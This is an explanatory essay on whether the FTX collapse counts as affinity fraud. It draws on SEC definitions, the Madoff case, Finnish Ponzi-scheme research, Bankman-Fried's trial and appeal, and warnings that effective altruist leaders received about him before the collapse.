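# Affinity fraud and the FTX collapse: lessons for effective altruism and AI-safety funding

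## What affinity fraud is, and what happened at FTX

In affinity fraud, someone who belongs to a group, or pretends to, uses the members' trust in one another to deceive them. The group can be a church, an immigrant community, a profession or people who share a cause. Many known cases are Ponzi schemes, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls the payments profit.

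The term entered a different debate after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of helping others. He had become one of its largest donors, and some of his money went to AI-safety research. Once it came out that FTX had been spending its customers' deposits, people inside and outside the movement asked whether he had used effective altruists the way a swindler uses a congregation, or whether his victims were simply customers who trusted an exchange. The answer depends a good deal on how affinity fraud is defined.

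### The definition

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, is the usual source for a definition of affinity fraud. The SEC's *Investor Alert* describes it as an investment scam that "preys upon members of identifiable groups", with religious and ethnic communities and the elderly as typical examples. The SEC's *Affinity Fraud* (2013) also lists professional groups. Neither text mentions movements built on ideas, but the alert's description could include them, since fraudsters "target any group they think they can convince to trust them".

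Real members of a group can commit affinity fraud, as can impostors. The SEC says the fraudsters frequently "are (or pretend to be)" members. In one of its cases, a Persian Jew from Los Angeles promoted a $7.5 million Ponzi scheme among the city's Persian Jews. In another, a former Marine took money from fellow veterans. A fraudster can sincerely hold a group's beliefs and keep its customs and still steal from its members.

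The respected members who recommend the investment are often sincere. The SEC writes that fraudsters commonly enlist leaders from within the group, who may not realise that the investment is a scam. Many of these leaders lose their own money in it. A pastor who recommends a fraud to his parish has usually made a mistake rather than committed a crime, and his sincerity is part of the reason parishioners believe him.

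Affinity fraud can also involve a real investment, including a working business. The SEC includes cases where the investment exists but the fraudster lies about important details, such as the risk of loss or his own track record.

### How it works

When a stranger offers a return of 15% a year, people normally ask where the money is held, who audits the accounts and whether the seller has a licence. This is due diligence, which means checking a person's or firm's record, accounts and controls before dealing with them. When the same offer comes from a member of their own church, these questions feel rude and unnecessary. People rely instead on in-group trust, which is trust given to someone because he belongs to their group, without separate evidence about him.

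That trust is often reasonable, because groups gossip and punish members who cheat. Membership is therefore some evidence that a man will return a borrowed car, but very little evidence that his trading firm keeps clients' money in a separate account. The fraudster needs people to extend their trust from dealings where it works to dealings where it doesn't. Most of the advice in the SEC's *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* is meant to counter this by having people use independent information instead of relying on the judgement of a friend, relative or co-worker.

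The next step is vouching, which means telling others that a person or venture can be trusted. When a respected member vouches for a venture, his listeners trust it because of a reputation he earned in other matters. He may be a fine doctor or a wise rabbi who can't read a balance sheet. Listeners seldom ask what he checked, and he may well have considered only the founder's manner and the fact that two friends had already invested.

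Those two friends matter because endorsements accumulate. The brochure calls the use of endorsements in sales the "Social Consensus" tactic, and gives the example of a promoter who mentions that his mother and half her church have invested. A newcomer who hears five people praise a founder feels that he has five pieces of evidence, but he has only one if four of them are relying on what the fifth told them.

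Affinity also protects the fraud once it is running, because members who become suspicious have reasons to keep quiet. Speaking up would embarrass the leader who brought them in, force them to admit they were foolish and perhaps hurt the group's reputation. The SEC notes that victims often try to work things out within the group instead of going to the authorities, particularly when respected leaders helped to recruit. Meanwhile, new members can keep joining, and to them the absence of complaints looks like a clean record.

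### Four endorsements: an invented example

How much difference does it make whether endorsements are independent? The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is ordinary probability.

Suppose 5% of the founders who seek money from a community are frauds. A member can check a founder, perhaps by reading the accounts and calling former colleagues. Honest founders pass the check 90% of the time and dishonest ones 30% of the time. The odds of fraud start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and each independent pass multiplies them by 0.30/0.90, or one third. Now suppose four people tell a newcomer that the founder is sound.

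| What lies behind the four endorsements | Odds of fraud | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent checks, all passed | 1 to 1,539 | about 0.06% |
| One check, passed, which the other three people repeat | 1 to 57 | about 1.7% |
| No check by anybody | 1 to 19 | 5% |

The newcomer hears the same four sentences in every row. If he assumes the top row and the truth is the middle one, he underestimates the danger by a factor of about 27. If the truth is the bottom row, the factor is 77. (The bottom row assumes that people would praise an honest and a dishonest founder equally readily, which seems about right for a charming one.)

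Four real checks can also provide little more evidence than one. If all four members read the same forged accounts, a forgery that gets past the first reader will probably get past the rest, so the chance of fraud stays near 1.7% however many people read them.

Even when members check a founder independently, their checks tell a newcomer little if they don't report problems. Suppose four members check, and anyone who finds a problem keeps quiet, so the newcomer learns only that someone looked and was satisfied. A dishonest founder will pass at least one of the four checks 76% of the time, and an honest founder nearly always will. Hearing about a pass therefore lowers the chance of fraud from 5% to only 3.8%.

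### Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme until his arrest in December 2008. He was Jewish, and much of the money he took in came through Jewish charities, clubs and family friendships. He did not advertise and he turned some people away, so an introduction to him felt like a favour.

Madoff did much of his recruiting through feeder funds, which collect clients' money and pass it to another manager. One of them, Fairfield Greenwich, had around $7 billion with him on paper. J. Ezra Merkin, a financier who was also president of a well-known Manhattan synagogue, passed him about $2 billion, and several of Merkin's investors learned only after Madoff's arrest where their money had gone. At Yeshiva University, Madoff was treasurer of the board while Merkin chaired the investment committee. The foundation of the writer Elie Wiesel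 lost about $15 million, nearly all it had. The JEHT Foundation, which funded criminal justice reform and whose donors had their wealth with Madoff, announced within days that it would close.

Madoff's last account statements showed a fictitious total of about $65 billion. The money that investors had paid in and not got back came to between $17 billion and $20 billion. A court-appointed trustee later recovered much of it, partly through clawback, in which a bankrupt estate recovers money it paid out before it failed. The Jewish women's organisation Hadassah, which had withdrawn more than it put in and knew nothing of the fraud, agreed to return $45 million.

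Checking would have helped, since the auditor of this supposedly enormous business was a practice with one active accountant in a suburban office. Harry Markopolos, an analyst from outside Madoff's circle, concluded from the returns alone that they could not be real, and he repeatedly warned the SEC from 2000 on. But the SEC failed to act on his warnings, and large European banks also put clients' money with Madoff. Shared identity explains how he drew in the charities but not the banks, so a single fraud can evidently be an affinity fraud for some of its victims and a more ordinary fraud for others.

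### What researchers have measured

The most detailed evidence on how this kind of trust spreads comes from Wincapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that ran from 2003 to 2008 and claimed to profit from sports betting and later from currency trading. One man ran it through a website. People could join only if a member invited them, and the member received €200 in virtual money for each recruit plus 20% of the recruit's virtual profits. After the collapse, the police questioned more than 3,000 investors and recorded who had invited whom. *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (Rantala, 2016) uses these records to reconstruct the scheme's growth.

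Wincapita ended with over 10,000 members, about 0.2% of the Finnish population, who had paid in more than €100 million. Most members recruited at most two others, but a few recruited a great many. The probability that a sponsor brought in k people roughly followed a power law, falling as k^−γ, where γ is a constant. Rantala compared the real network with a simulated one that had the same number of investors, share of recruiters and average number of recruits per recruiter, but spread the recruits more evenly. Word passed one link at a time reached every investor in 15 steps in the real network, compared with an average of 161 in the simulated one. A scheme of this kind can therefore spread through a handful of well-connected people, even if most members are not persuasive.

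Inviters tended to have slightly higher incomes and be slightly older than the people they invited, with median gaps of €9,450 a year and 1.4 years. In a related paper, *Keeping Up with the Ponzis*, Rantala (2017) found that people also invested more when their inviter had comparatively higher income, age and education, even after accounting for differences between inviters. This fits the idea that people trust a recommendation more when it comes from someone they respect, but it also fits envy. The inviter's income had its largest effect when it was just above the recruit's own, which Rantala reads as a sign that people were trying to keep up.

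Most members joined after their inviter had made a profit. The inviters had, in a sense, checked the investment, and they could honestly report that it paid. But a Ponzi scheme also pays until it collapses. As in the invented example, honest and dishonest operators pass this test equally often, so passing it should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether the operator was honest.

The Finnish police files also show that investors can mistake official silence for approval. In September 2007 a journalist suggested on television that Wincapita might be a Ponzi scheme. Many investors told the police that the coverage had strengthened their faith, because when the authorities took no visible action, they assumed someone had investigated the club and found it legitimate. In fact, the financial regulator had decided that Wincapita fell outside its supervision, and the police had no immediate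 cause to investigate because nobody had lost money yet.

The Wincapita findings carry over only partly to affinity fraud. Wincapita's members had no common faith or cause. They were friends, relatives and colleagues in long chains, with a cash reward for recruiting. The data therefore provide very good evidence about vouching but almost none about shared identity.

*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and Waymire, 2015) compares American Ponzi schemes that the SEC had pursued. Schemes tended to do better for the fraudster, as measured by duration, total money raised or his cut, when he had an affinity link to his victims, targeted the elderly or paid third parties to recruit. Ponzi schemes were also more common in states whose residents are more trusting in general. The average scheme lasted about four years. The average investment per victim was around $431,700, but the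 median was $87,800, which suggests that a few very rich victims pull the average up.

This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but it is a correlation among schemes that came to the SEC's attention. If groups settle some of these cases privately, small affinity frauds are the most likely to be missing from the data, and the remaining ones would look more successful than is typical. The direction of the correlation is probably right, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

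Ponzi investors lose more than the money stolen from them. *Household Responses to Phantom Riches* (Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues, 2023) uses Finnish administrative records to follow Ponzi investors' earnings before and after they joined. Because people joined at different dates, the researchers could separate the effect of joining from changes in the wider economy. Investors lost 6% of their labour income. The fall began when they joined, apparently because people who believe they are getting rich work less, and it deepened when the scheme collapsed. In the long run, the lost income came to twice the direct investment loss. Investors also later avoided investments managed by others, which is sensible for them but deprives honest fund managers of clients.

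### Four tests

The definition and the mechanism together give four things to look for in a disputed case:

1. The fraudster belongs to the group, or pretends to, and uses that identity to win its trust.
2. Members rely on that trust where they would otherwise have checked.
3. Respected members vouch for him to others.
4. Members of the group bear the losses.

The word "uses" in test 1 matters because a Methodist who robs a bank with Methodist depositors has not committed affinity fraud. Test 2 needs a comparison with outsiders. If professional investors with no tie to the group looked at the same founder and were also fooled, group trust may have added little. Test 3 is the easiest to establish, since vouching tends to leave a record in emails and public statements. Test 4 depends largely on what counts as a loss. The SEC's texts describe investors who hand over savings. A charity that receives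 a fraudster's money and later has to return it or loses its good name is also harmed, but not in the way those texts describe.

A case can meet some of these tests and fail others, or meet them for one group and not for another.

### FTX

Bankman-Fried studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then worked as a Wall Street trader. Within EA he was an example of earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. In 2017 he and other effective altruists founded Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm that drew early staff and money from the movement. Some of those staff walked out in 2018. FTX, an exchange where customers could buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies, followed in 2019. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker he backed, launched in February 2022 and funded AI safety and other long-term causes.

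Judge Barrington Parker (2026), in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, summarised the trial evidence on where the customers' money went. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written special privileges for Alameda into the exchange's code, including a $65 billion line of credit, and that some of the money customers thought they had deposited with FTX went into Alameda's bank account. When crypto prices fell in 2022, lenders recalled their loans to Alameda. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay them with FTX customers' money. Customer money also went into unrelated investments, political donations and real estate, while Bankman-Fried assured the public that it was safe.

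On 2 November 2022 a crypto news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff resigned that week.

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Bankman-Fried had testified that he thought Alameda's assets exceeded its debts, and on appeal he argued that the court had wrongly excluded evidence that customers could be repaid in full. The newsletter writer Molly White noted that FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic substantially helped to fund the customers' repayment. The appeals court still upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. Parker reasoned that the fraud was complete as soon as the money moved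 to Alameda, however strongly Bankman-Fried believed he could return it.

Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). He challenges the prosecution's use of evidence about customer losses and argues that the Eighth Amendment, which bars excessive fines, limits the forfeiture. The case was still pending in late October, with the government's response due on 16 November.

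## Was FTX an affinity fraud? Three answers

American law has no separate crime of affinity fraud, so the jury that convicted Bankman-Fried never had to decide whether FTX was an affinity fraud. Commentators have given three answers. Some think he exploited the trust of effective altruists, or of crypto users. Others think FTX was an ordinary fraud in which EA mattered little. Still others think effective altruists mainly gave him a good reputation, which he used to win other people's trust.

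### Effective altruists as the victims

Few writers have explicitly called FTX an affinity fraud. The crypto critic David Gerard did so in February 2023, in *Ineffective altruism*. He describes a con man who tells people "trust me, I'm one of you", and argues that the dedicated people in EA were cheated as badly as FTX's creditors.

The best evidence for this view comes from Alameda's first months. The firm made its first large profits by buying bitcoin in the United States, selling it in Japan, where the price was higher, and sending the proceeds back to repeat the trade. Each round left large sums with people in different countries who could have stolen them. Bankman-Fried relied on effective altruists to handle the money, including some who had never met.

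In *Going Infinite*, his book about Bankman-Fried, Michael Lewis treats this trust as something Wall Street firms could not have produced. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism* quotes him on this and also reports that Alameda's first hires and only early investors were effective altruists. White, in *Michael Lewis's Going Infinite*, calls the book an "admiring biography", which is a reason for some caution. But Nishad Singh, an early employee, had described the firm in much the same way before the collapse. He told Adam Fisher, who profiled Bankman-Fried for the venture capital firm Sequoia, that "everything was EA to start with", including the funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided a good part of the first $50 million.

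*Weird Internet Communities*, by the pseudonymous forum poster dubsartur (2022), reports that the financier Eric Falkenstein has compared this network to the Armenian merchants of the 16th and 17th centuries and to Chinese traders in Southeast Asia. Those traders could deal with each other over long distances because they shared a language, a religion and often a family. Falkenstein apparently doesn't use the term "affinity fraud". His comparison explains how a trading firm could work, and a network like that can be entirely honest. The networks also differed in how well they could deter cheating, which Falkenstein may or may not discuss. A merchant who cheated his diaspora could lose his credit, his customers and his children's marriage prospects, while young, unattached people who had known each other for a few years had much less power to punish one another.

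Alameda's effective altruist lenders look nothing like the victims of a Ponzi scheme. In 2018 Alameda made about $30 million in profit on about $40 million of capital, and the lenders took half of the profit.

Bankman-Fried's colleagues fared worse. He had registered Alameda in his name alone, although others understood that they would share ownership. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at the firm, wrote in a comment on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) that nobody saw this as a problem because they trusted each other as effective altruists. When a group of them fell out with Bankman-Fried in 2018, he kept the company and they left.

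If that account is right, it is probably the closest thing to affinity fraud in the story. A shared identity led people to skip a check that any lawyer would have insisted on, and they lost their stake as a result. However, the account comes from one side of a bitter split, and the dispute was not part of the criminal case.

This is hard to extend to FTX itself, because most of the people who lost money were not effective altruists. The exchange had more than nine million customer accounts by 2022, according to MIT Sloan's *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX* (2024). Effective altruists use 10,000 people as a rough figure for the size of their movement. Even if all of them had held accounts, they would have made up about 0.1% of the total.

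EA as a movement was exposed mainly because it received Bankman-Fried's money, and that exposure was serious. The blogger jefftk points out in *If Professional Investors Missed This* that the Future Fund was probably EA's biggest funder after Open Philanthropy, which is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and that many organisations suddenly had far less money than they had planned for. Still, Gerard's comparison with the creditors seems too strong, because the charities lost promised grants while the customers lost savings.

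Gerard also quotes an effective altruist who wrote in 2021 that "the current EA portfolio is highly tilted towards Facebook and FTX". He takes this as a sign of how hard Bankman-Fried and Ellison had promoted crypto to the movement. The writer more likely meant the fortunes of the movement's two largest donors. jefftk uses "portfolio" this way, to mean money the movement could expect to receive. Read this way, the quote is not evidence of where ordinary members kept their savings.

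EA may have helped Bankman-Fried find accomplices more than it helped him find victims. Ellison and Singh were both effective altruists who pleaded guilty. People who believe their boss will give the money away might do things they would refuse to do for a greedy boss. This is a guess about motives, but if it's right, shared identity was important to the fraud. That wouldn't make FTX an affinity fraud, because the shared identity would have drawn in accomplices rather than victims.

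### Crypto users as the victims

If the relevant group is crypto users, the losses fell on members of the group, as they do in an affinity fraud. *White Boy*, an essay published by the crypto exchange BitMEX, a competitor of FTX, makes roughly this case. It describes Bankman-Fried preaching to bitcoin believers "as if he was one of us" while promising traditional financiers a share of the new wealth. Lewis writes that Bankman-Fried saw his fortune as effective-altruist money "that he happened to obtain through crypto", which suggests that he was partly pretending to be a bitcoin believer.

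His standing in the industry rose further in the summer of 2022. Crypto prices had crashed, several large firms were failing, and FTX and Alameda offered some of them emergency loans. The press compared him to J. P. Morgan, the banker who organised rescues in the panic of 1907. At the same time, Alameda was repaying its own lenders with FTX customers' deposits. BlockFi, a crypto lender that FTX had propped up, had money stuck on the exchange when FTX collapsed, and BlockFi went bankrupt later the same month.

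According to accounts published after the collapse, FTX also pressed its employees to keep their own money on the exchange, and Alameda required companies it invested in to do the same. These practices increased the number of victims close to the firm, but through pressure rather than trust. A start-up that used FTX because its investor insisted, or a customer who came for the 8% interest on deposits, wasn't necessarily taken in by anyone's claim to belong to the same group.

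This version has a problem too. Committed bitcoin users have a slogan, "not your keys, not your coins", which warns against leaving coins with any exchange, so they were the people most likely to have kept their money off FTX. Most of the nine million accounts probably belonged to people who wanted to trade and felt no closer to the founder than a bank's customers feel to its chairman. The idea fits other crypto firms better, because their managers often knew Bankman-Fried and could easily have taken his rescues as proof that he was solvent.

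### An ordinary fraud

Soon after the collapse, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work influenced many effective altruists, told them that they were exaggerating their own importance. FTX had agreed to pay $210 million to put its name on TSM, an e-sports team, and had given roughly $140 million to EA causes. He argued that effective altruists imagined themselves at the centre of the story because they had heard far more about the grants than about the e-sports deal.

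Yudkowsky made the point with a joke about the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik. A month before the collapse, Ellison had reviewed one of Novik's books and praised the series' idea that a good person does the hard, frightening, right thing. Nobody would think Novik had caused the fraud, even if Ellison had advertised to clients that she loved the novels. Yudkowsky thought customers had much better reasons to trust FTX, such as its claim to be the first crypto exchange with accounts audited under standard American rules.

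The criminal case fits this view well. In the *Superseding Indictment* (2023), prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of promising customers that FTX would keep their assets separate, and of claiming publicly that the exchange operated independently of Alameda. A customer who had never heard of effective altruism could have believed both statements and lost their deposits. Taking clients' money to cover trading losses, in the hope of winning it back, is also a familiar pattern in finance.

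The comparison of sums is less convincing. The TSM contract was for ten years, so FTX had probably paid only part of the $210 million when it failed. The Future Fund had committed $132 million within about four months of its launch. FTX may well have spent more on EA than on TSM in 2022.

More importantly, spending is a poor measure of influence on trust. A sports sponsorship is expensive because it reaches millions of people, but few of them will think a company more honest because its logo is on a jersey. A respected philosopher can recommend a founder to a billionaire for nothing. EA also made its most important contribution in 2017, before there was an FTX to sponsor anything, when effective altruists gave Alameda its staff and capital. Yudkowsky's figures show that EA was a small part of a very large business, but not that the business would have existed without it.

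In arguing about FTX, effective altruists have compared the movement's share of the worst frauds with its share of the world's population. If the movement has 10,000 members in a world of 10 billion people, it makes up one millionth of the population. If it also produced one of the ten worst frauds in history, its share of those frauds is 100,000 times its share of the population (0.1 divided by 0.000001). But this result rests on a single case that people picked because it had already happened. The size of the fraud also depended heavily on a crypto boom, so it is weak evidence about the character of effective altruists.

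It makes more sense to count fraudsters than to rank frauds by size. One participant in the argument estimated that 1–2% of the companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator commit substantial fraud. At a rate like that, it is not very surprising that a movement that urged ambitious young people to get rich produced one criminal company. That isn't reassuring, but one case can't establish much in either direction.

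David Morris, a financial journalist who covered the collapse, takes nearly the opposite view from Yudkowsky. In his book *Stealing the Future*, he argues that EA gave Bankman-Fried an arrogant belief that the ends justify the means, and that this belief drove the fraud more than greed or negligence did. Moskovitz had raised a similar possibility within days of the bankruptcy, tweeting that EA had either encouraged the behaviour or provided a convenient rationalisation for it, and that "Either is bad" (quoted in Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt*, 2022).

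Bankman-Fried could have got such ideas elsewhere, though. He defended a strict form of utilitarianism, the view that only total well-being matters, in blog posts from around 2012, about when he discovered EA. His mother, the Stanford law professor Barbara Fried, wrote in 2020 that both her sons had become "take-no-prisoners utilitarians", like their father. Even if Morris is right about the motive, FTX wasn't necessarily an affinity fraud, because the beliefs that would have led Bankman-Fried to steal need not have helped him win his victims' trust.

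### A good name to show outsiders

William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded EA and introduced Bankman-Fried to earning to give, was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. After the collapse, he acknowledged that some of FTX's goodwill came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," he wrote, according to Fortune. He was describing what critics call reputation laundering, which means using gifts or respected associates to make a person or business look more trustworthy than it is.

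The plainest example is in the profile that Sequoia, an investor in FTX, published in September 2022 and withdrew in November. Fisher wrote that FTX's competitive advantage was ethical behaviour. Bankman-Fried followed the utilitarian Peter Singer, and Fisher said he preferred the libertarian Robert Nozick, but the kind of man he would rather trust with his money was "SBF, hands-down." In-group trust can't explain that sentence, because Fisher told readers he didn't share the philosophy, yet he treated it as a kind of assurance that money would be safe with Bankman-Fried.

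MacAskill also vouched for Bankman-Fried in private. In March 2022 he offered to put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, who was thinking about buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill said yes and called him "very dedicated to making the long-run future of humanity go well". MacAskill may have been sincere, but Musk was asking about a possible business partner, and MacAskill's description covered only Bankman-Fried's values, not his accounts or how he had treated earlier partners.

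*How Effective Altruism Power Brokers Helped Make Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), an opinion piece from the crypto news site CoinDesk, makes the harshest version of the charge. It accuses MacAskill and others of "publicly burnishing the FTX founder's image" after people had warned them about him in 2018, and of profiting from it. This could happen without bad faith. Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, warn that the movement could end up as "a lab and playground for wealthy donors". When a few rich people pay for most of a movement's work, its leaders have every reason to think well of them and will vouch for them when asked.

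However, customers came to FTX for the product and investors came for the returns. Traders liked its interface and being able to make large bets with borrowed money. According to MIT Sloan, FTX reported income of $388 million on revenue of $1.02 billion for 2021. Investors hoped it would become one of the world's great financial firms, and they hardly needed a connection to effective altruism to find that attractive.

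Investors had already valued FTX at $32 billion by the month the Future Fund launched, so the fund's grants came too late to help FTX attract that investment. Bankman-Fried's reputation as the billionaire who would give it all away was older and could have helped earlier. The Sequoia profile was publicity from a firm that already owned a stake, so it is good evidence of what Sequoia expected readers to find attractive but weak evidence of why Sequoia had invested.

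EA was also only one of Bankman-Fried's sources of respectability. When Musk's banker, Michael Grimes of Morgan Stanley, tried to interest Musk in him as an investor too, Grimes stressed that Bankman-Fried was a major Democratic donor, second only to Michael Bloomberg in giving to Joe Biden's campaign. If effective altruists had turned Bankman-Fried away, he could have kept buying respectability through political donations, and probably through some other kind of charity.

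FTX evidently thought EA's name had some value with customers, since it put up billboards with Sam Bankman-Fried's portrait and a line about making a global impact for good. Trading volume was 19% higher in the first half of 2022 than a year earlier, as he was becoming famous as a philanthropist. But FTX also bought a Super Bowl advertisement that February, and we can't separate the two effects using total volume alone. Without data on why people opened accounts, I won't guess how much difference EA's name made to them. The surviving examples of persuasion mostly involve investors and journalists, who had the time and motive to ask what sort of man he was.

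Even if the name mattered a great deal, FTX would differ from the SEC's cases, in which leaders recommend a swindler to their own group. Effective altruists recommended Bankman-Fried to people outside the movement, and outsiders lost most of the money.

### Did he mean it?

On 15 November 2022, four days after the bankruptcy filing, Bankman-Fried exchanged messages with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist involved in EA. She asked whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this wasn't all of it, but it was a lot. When she said he had been good at talking about ethics, he replied that he had to be, because "it's what reputations are made of, to some extent". He then mocked a game in which people recite the right shibboleths "and so everyone likes us".

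Many readers took this as a confession that his altruism was fake. It can also mean that only his respect for ordinary moral rules was a front, and that his utilitarianism was real. In the same conversation, he took back his earlier public statements that one shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good. On either reading, his description of his own motives deserves little weight, because he had just spent months lying about customers' money.

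His conduct is hard to interpret as well. A simple swindler might have cashed out in 2021 and disappeared, but Bankman-Fried kept working, sleeping on a beanbag in the office and making enormous bets. Yet, as Yudkowsky noted, he never set aside even a billion dollars for good causes while he still had it, which is strange for someone who wanted wealth only to give it away.

The SEC's definition of affinity fraud covers real members of a group as well as impostors, so Bankman-Fried's sincerity matters less than whether he used his membership to win other members' trust. His messages to Piper are better evidence about that than about his beliefs, since they show he knew that ethical talk earned him a reputation. But the "everyone" he had in mind was evidently much wider than effective altruism, which fits better with using the movement's good name on outsiders than with preying on its members.

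## What insiders knew and what better checks could have found

About half the staff of Bankman-Fried's first company quit in April 2018, and some of them told leading effective altruists why. Those leaders therefore had evidence about his character that outside investors probably lacked. But nobody who quit had seen him take FTX customers' money, because FTX didn't exist until the following year.

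### The walkout at Alameda

Bankman-Fried had started Alameda in the autumn of 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). By early 2018 the firm was losing money and its managers weren't sure how much they had left. According to Naia Bouscal, then a software engineer there, Alameda had no clear record of its trades and Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more (TIME, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, March 2023).

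About $4 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ripple had gone missing. In *Going Infinite*, Lewis writes that Bankman-Fried thought there was an 80% chance it would turn up and resisted telling investors about the loss. Lewis also describes a quarrel over a program that could trade by itself with the firm's $170 million. One colleague feared that the program could lose everything within an hour. Mac Aulay agreed that Bankman-Fried could run it if he and someone else watched it. She went home to sleep, and he switched it on and fell asleep.

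In early April, four executives called Sam Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley. They had prepared a document, which TIME obtained, accusing him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. They offered to buy him out if he resigned and said they would quit if he didn't. He listened in silence and refused the next day. The management team resigned, and so did roughly half of the 30 employees.

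The executives in the ownership dispute believed they had a deal that would have left Bankman-Fried with 40% of the firm. One employee who quit after about three months thinks the dispute was more complicated. Alameda had never signed papers for his shares, but it paid him their value in cash, and he thought most start-ups would have treated him less fairly. He also says Bankman-Fried let him warn prospective recruits not to join. He still considered Bankman-Fried a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings.

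### What the leaders heard

According to TIME's sources, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, to Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund, and to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. They raised Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, his control of the company and his sexual relationships with subordinates. In an email TIME reviewed, someone wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such worries as "rumor". Bouscal said MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay.

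MacAskill gave his own version a year later, in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024). He remembers hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed people badly and wanted to double down instead of accepting a lower return, but he doesn't list dishonesty. In a podcast interview from the same period, he also denied making a threat. He said he remembered his heated conversation with the person concerned as about something else, and that he had since contacted her and she didn't think he had meant to intimidate her.

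These accounts are hard to reconcile. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024), by an anonymous effective altruist, points out that MacAskill had not denied hearing ethical complaints. Several people who left Alameda, or reduced their investment, checked his account and told him it was accurate, which counts in his favour. Bouscal was close to Mac Aulay and heard about the disputed conversation from her. But lying was central to the executives' case in April 2018, so it would be odd if they had complained to the movement's leaders only about poor management.

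The dispute reached CEA's board, which included Bankman-Fried. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported that the trustees considered the allegations and took no action. MacAskill says that he asked the investor closest to the dispute whether Bankman-Fried should leave the board, and that the investor saw no need. Bankman-Fried stepped down in 2019.

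### Why the warnings faded

The people who left Alameda had expected it to fail. Instead, Alameda and FTX made fortunes, and Sequoia invested. MacAskill concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured, and some of the critics thought so too. MacAskill quotes a comment in which one of them wrote that he had "conceded epistemic defeat". During 2022, people with old grievances advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or traded on FTX.

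But the critics had claimed both that Bankman-Fried would ruin the firm and that he misled people about money. The profits were strong evidence against the first claim but had little bearing on the second, because someone who lies to investors can still make money, especially while crypto prices are rising.

The critics' later friendliness is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Bankman-Fried was by then paying for a large part of the movement's work, and anyone who kept away from him gave up grants and jobs. But this doesn't explain why some former colleagues kept much of their own savings on FTX, which they must have believed was safe.

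This does not make the 2018 complaints evidence of the later theft. The early employees told TIME that they had no "smoking gun", and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019. When Bouscal complained that Bankman-Fried treated all the money as "one pool", she meant Alameda's spending money and its trading capital, which a firm that trades for itself can mix without stealing.

Misreporting numbers to investors is more serious, and doing it deliberately can be fraud. The victims in 2018 would have been Alameda's backers, mainly the effective altruist donors Luke Ding and Jaan Tallinn, whom Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried's empire* (2022) identified. The complaints were a good reason not to take Bankman-Fried's word about other people's money, and FTX's customers later relied on his word.

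One effective altruist, commenting on MacAskill's post, wrote that in November 2021 they had estimated a 10% chance per year that FTX would lose customers' funds. The commenter was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud, but also worried that FTX was spending its dollars to prop up the price of its own tokens. One person who heard these concerns had forgotten most of them when the commenter later checked. By March 2022 the commenter had lowered the estimate to 5%, and later lost some savings in the bankruptcy. Forecasters on the website Metaculus that March gave FTX a 1.3% chance of defaulting on customer funds during the year.

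The most alarming warning came in July 2022, when, according to The New Yorker, someone told a private Slack group of EA leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. A member of the group remembered "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill has said he doesn't recall seeing the message. If the report is right, this warning, unlike the 2018 complaints, concerned a possible crime and came when Alameda was already using customers' deposits to repay its lenders. But it was second-hand, and it apparently gave no details that the leaders could have checked.

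### The Mintz investigation

After the collapse, Effective Ventures (EV), the parent charity of CEA, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including trustees and the leaders of its projects, knew of the criminal fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this and added that Ellison, Wang and Singh had testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew.

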